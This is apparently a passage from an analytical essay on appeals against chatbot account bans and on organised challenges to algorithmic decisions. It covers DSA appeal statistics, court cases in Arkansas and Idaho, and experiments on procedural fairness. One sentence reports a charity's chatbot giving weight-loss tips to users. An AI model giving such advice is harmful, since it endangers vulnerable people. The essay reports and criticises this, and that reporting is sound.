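Another wave of complaints began on 7 November, from people with free developer accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) labels the reports unverified.

ifeng's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026) describes two of the cases. One Pro subscriber, who said he belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity work and protected his account with a physical security key, got an error message but no email explaining the ban. He suspected that connecting through servers in different countries had triggered it. OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle appeals in public and directed him to the link in the ban email, or to a form if he had received no email. It didn't explain the ban.

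The other subscriber learned that OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier. The user denied having another account and appealed, but the appeal was rejected after about an hour. The four-year subscriber whose appeal reportedly failed in about a minute complained the next day. According to the same Russian report, the other rejection took a few minutes.

If these stories are true, the speed of the rejections is suspicious but doesn't prove a mistake, since a reviewer might need only a minute to recognise a spam account. OpenAI had admitted days earlier, in the reverse-engineering dispute, that it does ban people by mistake. But it hasn't disclosed how many accounts it closed in November, why it closed them or whether the cases are connected.

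### When outsiders review the decision

The best evidence on outside review comes from social media disputes under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre doesn't handle appeals from users banned from chatbots.

The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and decided 10,285. Reviewers examined the disputed content in 2,907 of these cases. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59 per cent, and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 decisions were defaults against the platform. The centre asks the platform for the content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user without seeing it. Including defaults, the centre ruled against the platform in 9,092 cases,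 or 88 per cent.

| What the dispute was about | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after review | Defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Accounts the platform suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The defaults make it impossible to know how often the platforms were right. They were wrong in anywhere from 17 per cent of the decided disputes, if every default involved a correct decision, to 88 per cent, if every default involved a mistake.

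The centre has the least evidence on account suspensions, which most closely resemble chatbot bans. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta, which owns both, supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes claimed that they couldn't find the content, and sometimes sent the text from the user's profile instead, which was little help. The overturn rate of 35 per cent therefore rests on a small and probably unrepresentative group of cases.

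Even the 59 per cent isn't an error rate for social media as a whole. People who complain to an outside body may have unusually strong cases, and campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech disputes because they expected to find violations. The centre also judges whether a platform followed its own rules, with some regard to human rights, so it wouldn't usually help someone who thinks the rule itself is bad.

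Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions aren't binding. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes that three civil society organisations had brought over content left online, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, and Meta in about 13 per cent. If a user wins by default and her account stays closed, no one has reviewed or reversed the closure.

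### Millions of complaints to the platforms

Outside disputes are rare compared with complaints to the platforms themselves. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and the platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them. Appeals have corrected about 50 million decisions, many more than courts could have handled.

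Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the official reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed their original decision in 17.7 million of them, or 39 per cent. The clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent, TikTok 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

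Maynard overstates the value of the reversal rate in calling it the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate. A high rate can mean careless decisions or a willingness to correct them. At SHEIN, it might mean that the company removes products too readily or that sellers supply a missing document after removal. A low rate at YouTube could come from accurate moderation, reviewers who are reluctant to reverse decisions, or many hopeless complaints.

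Hopeless complaints do seem common there. Platforms suspended users 1,654,304 times in those six months for making manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube made 1,516,915 of these suspensions. That supports the worry that people can overload an appeals process, but it also shows that a platform can keep handling millions of complaints while restricting users it considers abusive. However, YouTube decides for itself which complaints are unfounded, and Maynard's figures don't measure how often it suspends someone who had a reasonable case.

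Only 14,989 disputes reached outside bodies in the same period, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that ended in a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. Maynard wonders whether stronger cases reach this stage or platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. Default decisions could explain much of the figure, since Appeals Centre Europe also gets a result above 85 per cent if it counts them. An earlier European Commission figure is lower, with outside bodies overturning the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

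Anthropic's 10.6 per cent is lower than most of these rates, but it can't be fairly compared with them. It concerns entire accounts, an unknown number of them fake, while a dispute on SHEIN may concern one product listing.

### The errors nobody appeals

Every rate given so far depends on somebody complaining. In the invented example, the 1,000 abusers the classifier missed have no reason to complain, and their victims may not know what is happening.

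Some missed cases come to light later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which Vedomosti puts at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The estimate comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which explains that detecting, investigating and acting on violations takes time. These customers kept their access until Anthropic identified them and acted, and a banned user's appeal wouldn't have exposed them any sooner. The estimate can't include customers Anthropic has never identified.

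Social media users can report some harms that monitoring misses, because they can see one another's posts. If a user disputes a platform's decision to leave content up and the platform doesn't send that content, Appeals Centre Europe can view it through the user's link. But when a stalker writes about a woman in a private conversation with a chatbot, she can't report the messages because she hasn't seen them, and nobody can view them through a link.

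People who report harmful answers may get no response. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form with an account for a 13-year-old in Ireland. Its researchers reported 20 harmful answers about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Two weeks later they had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). This was a small test using one account, and in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) OpenAI promises to tell people about enforcement only "as appropriate", so staff may have read reports that they didn't answer. But a user who hears nothing can't tell whether there is a decision to contest.

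Appeals against decisions on users' reports can fail just as completely. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 such appeals on Tumblr, the company's social network, in the first half of 2025. Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. The procedure corrected no decisions, either because hardly anyone used it correctly or because Tumblr defined a valid appeal very narrowly.

Other mistakes never produce a report. A woman who gets a warning after asking about an overdose of her own medication may stop asking. She keeps her account, so there is no ban to appeal, and the provider sees a user who stopped doing something suspicious.

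### Checking a random sample

A provider can find mistakes that nobody contests by checking a random sample of its decisions. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 cases from the bans that nobody appealed. In the invented example, if half of the abusers appeal, that group contains 90,000 innocent users and 4,500 abusers. The auditors would find about 950 wrongful bans, an error rate of about 95 per cent. A provider that looked only at its overturn rate of 55 per cent would have underestimated how inaccurate its classifier was.

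Anthropic could use the same method on its roughly 11 million unappealed bans. If auditors found 100 mistakes in a random sample of 1,000, the best estimate would be 1.1 million wrongful bans, with a margin of error of about 200,000. If they found only one, the best estimate would be about 11,000, but it would be very uncertain. The auditors could also count how many of the accounts were fake. The audit would cost $30,000 at $30 a case, the cost assumed earlier for reviewing an appeal.

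The auditors would have to choose the cases themselves and have a right to the files. Appeals Centre Europe's experience shows the risk of letting a platform decide what to hand over. The auditors should also judge each case before learning what the first reviewer decided, since knowing that decision could lead them to repeat it.

Random checks are much less efficient at finding abusers whom monitoring has missed. In the example, only about one unflagged user in 100,000 is an abuser, so a sample of 1,000 has roughly a 1 per cent chance of including any. Auditors would need to examine about 300,000 accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Nearly all of those accounts would belong to innocent people, whose private conversations the auditors would have to read. Users could reasonably object to an audit on that scale, because it is itself a form of monitoring.

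Auditors could intrude on fewer people by sampling only accounts that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If 100,000 accounts fell in that range and half of the missed abusers were among them, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them. The provider would learn whether its threshold was too high, but nothing about abusers whose conversations looked entirely innocent.

Auditors also don't hear the user's side of the story, as they would in an appeal. An auditor who reads a murder scene without knowing that the user is a novelist may make the same mistake as the classifier. The provider could therefore invite the users in its sample to explain themselves before the auditors decide. People with throwaway accounts probably wouldn't answer, but some users who hadn't bothered to appeal would.

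## What organised challenges have achieved

A successful appeal usually leaves the rule behind the decision in place, so people who want to change the rule generally have to organise, through lawsuits, petitions, protests or complaints to a regulator. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 such challenges.

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. After adding cases from two academic studies and the news, and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and excluded manifestos and general online complaints. They stopped collecting when further cases showed no new kinds of challenge, response or outcome.

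One researcher coded every case and wrote a timeline, and two others each checked half. The three disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and resolved the disagreements by finding more sources.

People directly affected by the AI system took part in 26 of the 43 challenges, but acted alone in only two. In one, a customer challenged Air Canada because its chatbot had misled them about a fare. In the other, a person accused McDonald's of collecting voiceprints at a drive-through. In the other 24, those affected had help from campaign groups, unions, professional bodies or regulators. Challengers objected to a system's decisions, its design, the use of AI for a particular purpose, the institution's conduct or the data centres behind the system. Many first objected to one harmful decision, then questioned the system's design.

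Pi and colleagues sort the institutions' responses into six kinds:

| Response | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justifying the system | 20 | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an algorithm for exam grades "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Houston's school district treated a formula for rating teachers as proprietary |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that employers made the decisions |
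| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | The robotaxi company Cruise first left out of its report that a car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting challenges | 9 | São Paulo claimed that facial recognition in its metro was exempt from data protection law |
| Making small concessions or delaying | 5 | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on meanwhile |

The numbers come from counting the codes in their case table, and are probably too low, because the paper also describes tactics that the table omits. The same table gives these outcomes, with some cases counted more than once:

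| Outcome | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation abandoned the system or plan | 16 |
| It repaired the system | 5 |
| Laws, policies or institutional practices changed | 15 |
| Individuals received money or got back what they had lost | 7 |
| Nothing substantial had changed | 13 |

At least one thing changed in 30 of the 43 cases, but this doesn't mean 70 per cent of challenges succeed. One of the two academic studies was about algorithms that organisations had abandoned, so successful challenges were more likely to be included. News coverage can have the same effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 challenges succeed, and reporters cover half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures. They would cover 50 successes and 45 failures, so more than half of the challenges in the news would be successes, although the true rate was 10 per cent.

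Some outcomes are also coded generously. San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies is coded as a reform, although voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance in 2024. Idaho is coded as having abandoned a tool that it was still using in 2025.

### Arkansas: a court order without an approved alternative

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for carers who help people live at home. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients, explains that from 2016 nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm then put each person in one of 23 groups with a set number of hours. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

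After the Arkansas Department of Human Services adopted an algorithm to set hours of care, nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial number of hours. Officials pointed out that others had gained hours, and defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than nurses. According to the department, seven recipients sued in January 2017 over the way it had adopted the algorithm.

Seven people sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services over an algorithm that set their hours of home-based care. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), records their claim that the algorithm had cut hours by an average of 43 per cent. The department argued that they should have used its own appeals procedure first. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument, and in November 2017 it upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's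 *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the order applied only to the people who had sued, so everyone else remained subject to the algorithm.

In May 2018 a lower court permanently barred the department from using the algorithm. The department could not go back to letting nurses decide the hours, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department issued an emergency rule so that it could keep using the algorithm, and the court held the department in contempt.

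The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of the earlier order (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia). Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented. He thought the department had circumvented the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports.

The lawsuit challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm, so the state could try to adopt it again through a different procedure after losing. In 2019, it replaced the algorithm with a different assessment tool. A 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail.

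### Idaho: a trade secret meets due process

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho have a yearly Medicaid budget for support at home. In 2011 the state told many of them that it was reducing their budgets. According to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News, the cuts were as high as 42 per cent and the state did not explain them. Officials first told the 12 people who sued that the budget formula was a trade secret, then offered to show it to them if they signed a confidentiality agreement (Associated Press, 2016), which the group refused to do.

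Their lawyers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho and a private firm, argued that the state could not take away benefits without giving people a fair chance to object. The state's secrecy therefore became part of the case against it, and the lawyers did not have to design a better formula.

Judge Winmill's 2016 ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the tool worked. Software started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on an assessment form. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments. The state had begun building the tool with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733, because so many were incomplete or implausible, including one that listed a budget of $24 million.

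Officials estimated that the tool would set budgets too low for up to 15 per cent of people. Idaho had once let staff reconsider the budgets, and they had raised 62 per cent of them, but the state had abolished that step.

Anyone could appeal, but few could do so effectively. People who appealed had to show that their "health and safety" required more money, although nobody had defined the phrase. The state didn't explain why it had refused a request. Hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change a budget. They also wouldn't let people use the assessment booklet as evidence, even though a few points in it could be worth thousands of dollars. The state didn't pay anyone to help the 859 people who had no guardian and didn't live with a close relative to appeal.

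Winmill weighed the *Mathews* factors and found that both the tool and the appeals process violated due process. He ordered the state to define the standard, find every participant a representative, allow the booklet into hearings and plan regular tests of the tool. An official had testified that the state always meant to test the tool, but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit. The challenge had delayed testing that might have revealed the errors sooner.

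A court order restored more than $16 million in assistance to people whose budgets Idaho had cut, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The parties then settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that the agreement keeps each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until a new system is ready, and requires the state to train and pay people to help with appeals.

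The new system never arrived. The parties had hoped to have one by 2019, and the state missed a later court deadline of June 2022. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked to see the manual for the replacement tool, but its publisher refused. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that when a budget cut raised concerns about the assessment, a judge told the parties to work out a plan for disclosing the manual. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another tool. The plaintiffs' lawyers had sat on the working group that evaluated the options, but apparently nobody had asked whether the manual was confidential.

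The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the state in contempt, mainly because it had decided to delay the new tool without asking for more time. The penalty was mild. Judge Winmill ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring its progress, but refused to change the interim rules because that would take effort away from finding a new tool. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

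In April 2026 Idaho still had no new budget tool, and state legislators had just cut payments to supported living providers by $21.8 million. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), some argued that earlier increases had been meant for expanded services and the new tool, which a court order in the lawsuit had prevented. The plaintiffs had protected their budgets, but the delay gave legislators a reason to pay their care providers less.

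### Exam grades and childcare benefits

The UK cancelled A-level exams, which decide most university places, during the pandemic in 2020. Teachers in England proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. A strong student at a school with a weak record could therefore get a worse grade than her teachers had proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades, with state schools affected most.

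Students had to appeal through their schools and could not challenge their place in the ranking. But they all received their results on 13 August and could compare them immediately. They protested in the streets and threatened legal action, and on 17 August the government switched to the teachers' grades. Senior officials lost their posts, and Parliament held an inquiry.

The government could act so quickly because it already had teachers' grades to use instead, whereas Arkansas couldn't go back to nurses' judgement. Using the teachers' grades had drawbacks, since more than a third of entries received an A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before, and universities had to find places for the extra students.

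From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits, often treating them as fraudsters. An algorithm that helped decide whom to investigate counted foreign or dual nationality as a risk factor. Families waited years for an admission of wrongdoing. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Compensation and reform have continued since.

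The parents had a right of appeal, but the courts accepted the rule that was ruining them. The Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), describes how the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire allowance over small paperwork mistakes. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. Removing nationality from the algorithm would have made the selection fairer, but the selected families would still have faced ruinous bills. Parents, a persistent lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually got the rule changed.

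### A company that didn't pay and a contract that didn't end

European regulators have been largely unable to enforce their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company whose facial recognition database contains photographs collected from the internet. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in Europe. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company's executives, who might find a prosecution harder to ignore than the fines if they wanted to travel to Europe.

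The company was more responsive in Canada, where its customers included the national police. It stopped offering its service there in July 2020, within months of privacy commissioners opening an investigation. Leaving Canada was probably cheaper than fighting to stay, while paying the European fines would have cost the company tens of millions of euros and gained it little.

Google's employees had more influence over their employer, but on only one of two contracts. In 2018 they learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned. Within about three months, Google announced that it would let the contract expire in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

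Since 2021 hundreds of workers have protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The contract was still in place in 2024, and the companies said it was not for military work. Pi and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the contract's terms, which prevent the companies from withdrawing services in response to a boycott. But the Nimbus protest also had fewer signatories, and the contract was worth far more, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

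Even the Maven victory was limited. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles.

### What separates quick success from failure

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the outcomes: how clearly people could trace the harm to someone, how visible and united the challengers were, what it would cost the institution to give way, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. Much of the contrast between the cases here comes down to three conditions:

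| Case | Could people trace the harm? | Was there a cheap alternative? | Could a forum enforce a change? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-levels | Yes | Yes, teachers' grades | Perhaps, but nobody needed it | Withdrawn in four days |
| Arkansas | Yes | No | Partly | Replaced after about three years |
| Idaho | Yes | No | Yes for budgets, weakly for a new tool | Budgets restored, tool not replaced |
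| Dutch benefits | Only slowly | Yes, in principle | Not until 2019 | Compensation after years of harm |
| Clearview in Europe | Yes | No, the database is its business | No | Fines largely unpaid |
| Project Maven | It was mostly anticipated | Yes, letting the contract expire | No | Google left |
| Project Nimbus | It was disputed | No | No | Contract still in place in 2024 |

Other challenges have succeeded quickly, as the A-level one did. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left most of its frontline junior doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccines. The doctors protested, and within days the hospital apologised and had people allocate the doses instead. An American eating disorders charity suspended its chatbot soon after users showed that it was giving weight-loss tips.

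However, a challenge can end quickly without achieving anything. Pi and colleagues list 13 cases that ended in the year they began, and three achieved nothing, including a hunger strike outside Anthropic and the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models.

They also claim that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. The Clearview case supports this, because no one could collect the fines despite years of publicity and well-documented violations. In Idaho, too, a strong legal case could not produce a working tool.

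The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. The employees who opposed Maven had no court ruling in their favour and objected to harm that had mostly not happened yet, but the company needed their skills and could leave the project at little cost. Arkansas had no approved alternative when it lost in court, but it replaced its algorithm a year later. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, restricted teenagers' access before any court had decided the lawsuits families had brought. Publicity and pressure from regulators seem to have made up for the lack of a judgment.

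The cases better support a more cautious claim, that what a challenge needs depends on the outcome it seeks. A court can restore people's money even if it cannot build a replacement tool. A forum with enforcement power matters most when an institution is reluctant to change, and hardly matters when change is easy.

Even this version needs a better test. Pi and colleagues knew how each case had ended when they identified the factors, so they could easily have inferred from an institution's refusal to give way that it had no good alternative. Researchers could instead rate the factors at the start of many disputes, including obscure ones, and see which ratings predicted the results.

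### From challenging AI systems to challenging monitoring

Most of these people wanted an institution to change or withdraw a system that made decisions about them. Someone who challenges monitoring, by contrast, wants to change who is watched, what is recorded or what happens next. The Dutch case is the closest of the four to a challenge to monitoring, because the algorithm selected families for investigation, and those wrongly flagged had to prove they weren't fraudsters.

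Ten of the 43 cases concern surveillance or biometric data, such as Amazon's tracking of warehouse workers, and six of those led to some change. Of the 15 cases about bias and the allocation of benefits, jobs or grades, 13 led to some change. This could mean surveillance is harder to challenge, but the numbers are small, and more of the allocation cases came from the study of abandoned algorithms.

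None of the 43 challenges concerned an AI company's scanning of chatbot conversations for misuse. The nearest is the opposition to Apple's plan to check photographs on people's devices for child sexual abuse material. Apple announced the plan in August 2021, paused it a month later after objections from privacy groups, and eventually cancelled it. Apple hadn't started scanning, so it could back down without dismantling anything.

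Traceable harm probably matters for challenges by chatbot users too, which puts them at a disadvantage. A-level students got their results on the same morning and knew whose algorithm to blame, whereas companies ban chatbot users one at a time, often without giving reasons. This strengthens the case for the evidentiary rights discussed earlier.

Providers have an easy alternative for meeting some objections to monitoring. Anthropic, for instance, could tell Fable 5 users about downgrades and still keep the restriction. But a provider asked to stop looking for murder threats has no substitute like the teachers' grades, and agreeing would put other people at risk.

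Enforcement carries over least well. The constitutional guarantee of due process that decided the Idaho case doesn't bind private companies. German works councils and European data protection authorities can limit private monitoring, though the French fine did not immediately change Amazon's practices.

In Idaho's dispute over secrecy, the publisher of the original assessment booklet argued that confidentiality stopped people from "teaching to the test". AI providers keep their classifiers secret for the same reason. Winmill thought a protective order and access to only the relevant pages could deal with most of the risk. That compromise would suit a novelist who has been banned from an AI service and has a lawyer, but it is riskier for threat detection.

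People who want *more* monitoring have sometimes done better. The Idaho plaintiffs persuaded the court that the state should test its tool regularly, although they are still waiting for a new tool. In 2023, after Cruise's first report omitted that a pedestrian had been dragged, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit, and Cruise recalled its cars to update their software. Cruise needed that permit every day, so the department didn't have to spend years asking a court to make the company comply.

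## Whether having a say changes what monitoring achieves

A successful challenge can change a rule without making monitoring work better. Supporters of contestation tend to expect both. Abiri, for instance, claims that people accept decisions that they can properly contest. But acceptance is only part of what a say might affect. It helps to separate four outcomes:

- *Perceived fairness.* Do people think the monitoring, or a decision based on it, is fair?
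- *Compliance.* Do they keep to the rules that the monitoring enforces?
- *Caution.* Do they give up lawful activities because someone may be watching? Researchers call this a chilling effect.
- *Accuracy and harm.* Does monitoring make fewer mistakes, and do fewer people get hurt?

Giving users a say can improve their opinion of a provider without reducing its mistakes. Suppose a provider wrongly closes 100 accounts a month, then adds a box where users can give their side. If nobody reads what they write, users may think better of the provider, but it will still wrongly close 100 accounts a month. Another provider could halve its mistakes by fixing a classifier, and its users might never notice.

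### Voice without influence

Psychologists use "voice" for any chance to express a view to whoever is deciding, whether or not it changes the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported the classic experiment on it in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, and the rest had no say. The experimenters also varied whether students received relevant information, irrelevant information or none.

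Students who spoke before the goal was set thought the decision was fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. Relevant information also raised the fairness ratings. Feeling in control of the goal explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

One explanation for the rest is that being asked for an opinion is a sign of respect. In two later studies, people appraised their own written assignments as part of the marking. Those who felt their views were appreciated thought the process fairer, but there was no significant link between believing they had influenced the mark and thinking the process fair.

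In a review of research on fairness, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) observe that people judge an institution mainly by its procedures, while their satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result seems fair. They also argue that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad result. A banned user who receives a courteous hearing may therefore still resent the ban but think better of the provider.

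Procedural fairness is as useful to a dishonest institution as to an honest one that has to disappoint people, and it is the psychological basis of participation-washing. In a 2005 review, the legal scholar Robert MacCoun called it a "double-edged sword" because authorities can use it to placate people without giving them what they are owed.

Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that giving participants a say could backfire when they learned that their peers also considered the result unfair. The researchers called this the frustration effect. Banned users often compare their experiences on forums, so an appeals process that has no real effect might anger them more than having none. This is a guess based on a laboratory study whose participants weren't appealing against a ban.

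### Appeals against algorithmic decisions

Appeals have done less well in experiments on algorithmic decisions than voice did in the goal-setting study. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs made people think the decisions were fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

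*AppealMod* (2023), a paper about appeals on the discussion site Reddit, points out that participants in the experiment responded to hypothetical scenarios in which nothing they wrote could change the unwelcome outcome. This may explain the null result, and it makes the experiment better evidence about failed appeals than about appeals in general. The result still matters because failed appeals are common.

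Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked a different question and got a positive result. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the decision, whether a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and what Kim could do about a rejection. Kim had either no appeal, a second look by the same decision-maker with new information from Kim, or a new decision by a different person. Each participant saw one of the 24 combinations.

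The right to appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared 0.14). The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Explanations improved ratings of the information that Kim received (partial eta squared 0.22). Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if it made no difference as if it did.

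Participants still didn't think that Kim had much of a say. These are their average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3:

| | No appeal | Same decision-maker looks again | New human reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim can express a view | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim can influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Every figure is below the midpoint. The appeal had its largest effect on a question about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which comes close to asking whether an appeal exists. Yurrita and colleagues call that effect "somewhat unsurprising". The comparison may also overstate the benefit of appeals, because participants in the no-appeal group read that the bank had ruled out appeals for lack of time, which makes the bank look careless.

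Kim's story ends before anyone decides an appeal, so the experiment suggests that people approve of having a right to appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment suggests that appealing unsuccessfully does little for them. Both findings could be true of the same provider, whose users might like the appeals policy when they sign up but think no better of the provider after it rejects their appeal.

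People can also overlook what makes an appeal work. Participants valued the right to appeal about equally whether or not the bank had explained its decision. But the legal cases that Stewart collected suggest that an appeal is much harder to win when the person doesn't know the reasons for the decision. A provider that relied on satisfaction surveys could conclude that it didn't need to give reasons.

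Some objections don't fit into an appeal. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a loan decision. Twenty-eight said the factors or their weights, and ten said the use of AI. Participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment also used their appeals to question the purpose of moderation and the idea of automating it, and to criticize its inconsistency.

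In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) partly retested the finding on human oversight in a setting much closer to monitoring, the detection of illegal holiday rentals. They used a system proposed by the city of Amsterdam as their example. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city used either an algorithm alone or an algorithm together with a person. Participants thought the combination was more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. Adding a person seemed to affect perceived fairness by changing participants' views of the decision-maker's ability and integrity.

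The second experiment suggests that people may care about a human's involvement when they can see what that person contributes. It doesn't overturn the first, because the two differ in subject, measures and what the human did. It also didn't test whether property owners should be able to contest a finding.

Results also seem to matter more than procedures. In an experiment with American Facebook users, whether people agreed with a moderation decision affected how legitimate they considered it more than who had made it did. They considered panels of experts more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, which gives reason to doubt that a randomly chosen user panel would win the public's trust. In another experiment, 929 participants judged AI systems that allocate resources, and getting a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness better than transparency did.

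Researchers have also studied people who want monitoring to do more. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,936 Americans reported inappropriate posts using different versions of a reporting form. A text box made them feel more able to voice their views, and showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent. But the data fully supported only two of the 12 hypotheses. The experiment ended once participants submitted their reports, so it can't show whether the text box led moderators to act on more harmful posts.

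Real appeals involve problems that hypothetical ones leave out. Are's paper *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines the experiences of people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. She found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that left room for discrimination and fraud. Someone whose livelihood depends on an account has far more reason to care about the result than a participant reading about Kim.

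### Whether monitored people comply

People who think a system is unfair don't necessarily act differently. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports three experiments in which people dealt repeatedly with an AI model that judged them, and could stop taking part or invest in improving their chances. Participants thought the model was less fair when it was biased against their group, but they were no less willing to continue or to invest in improving. A provider therefore can't infer from continued use that users consider its system fair.

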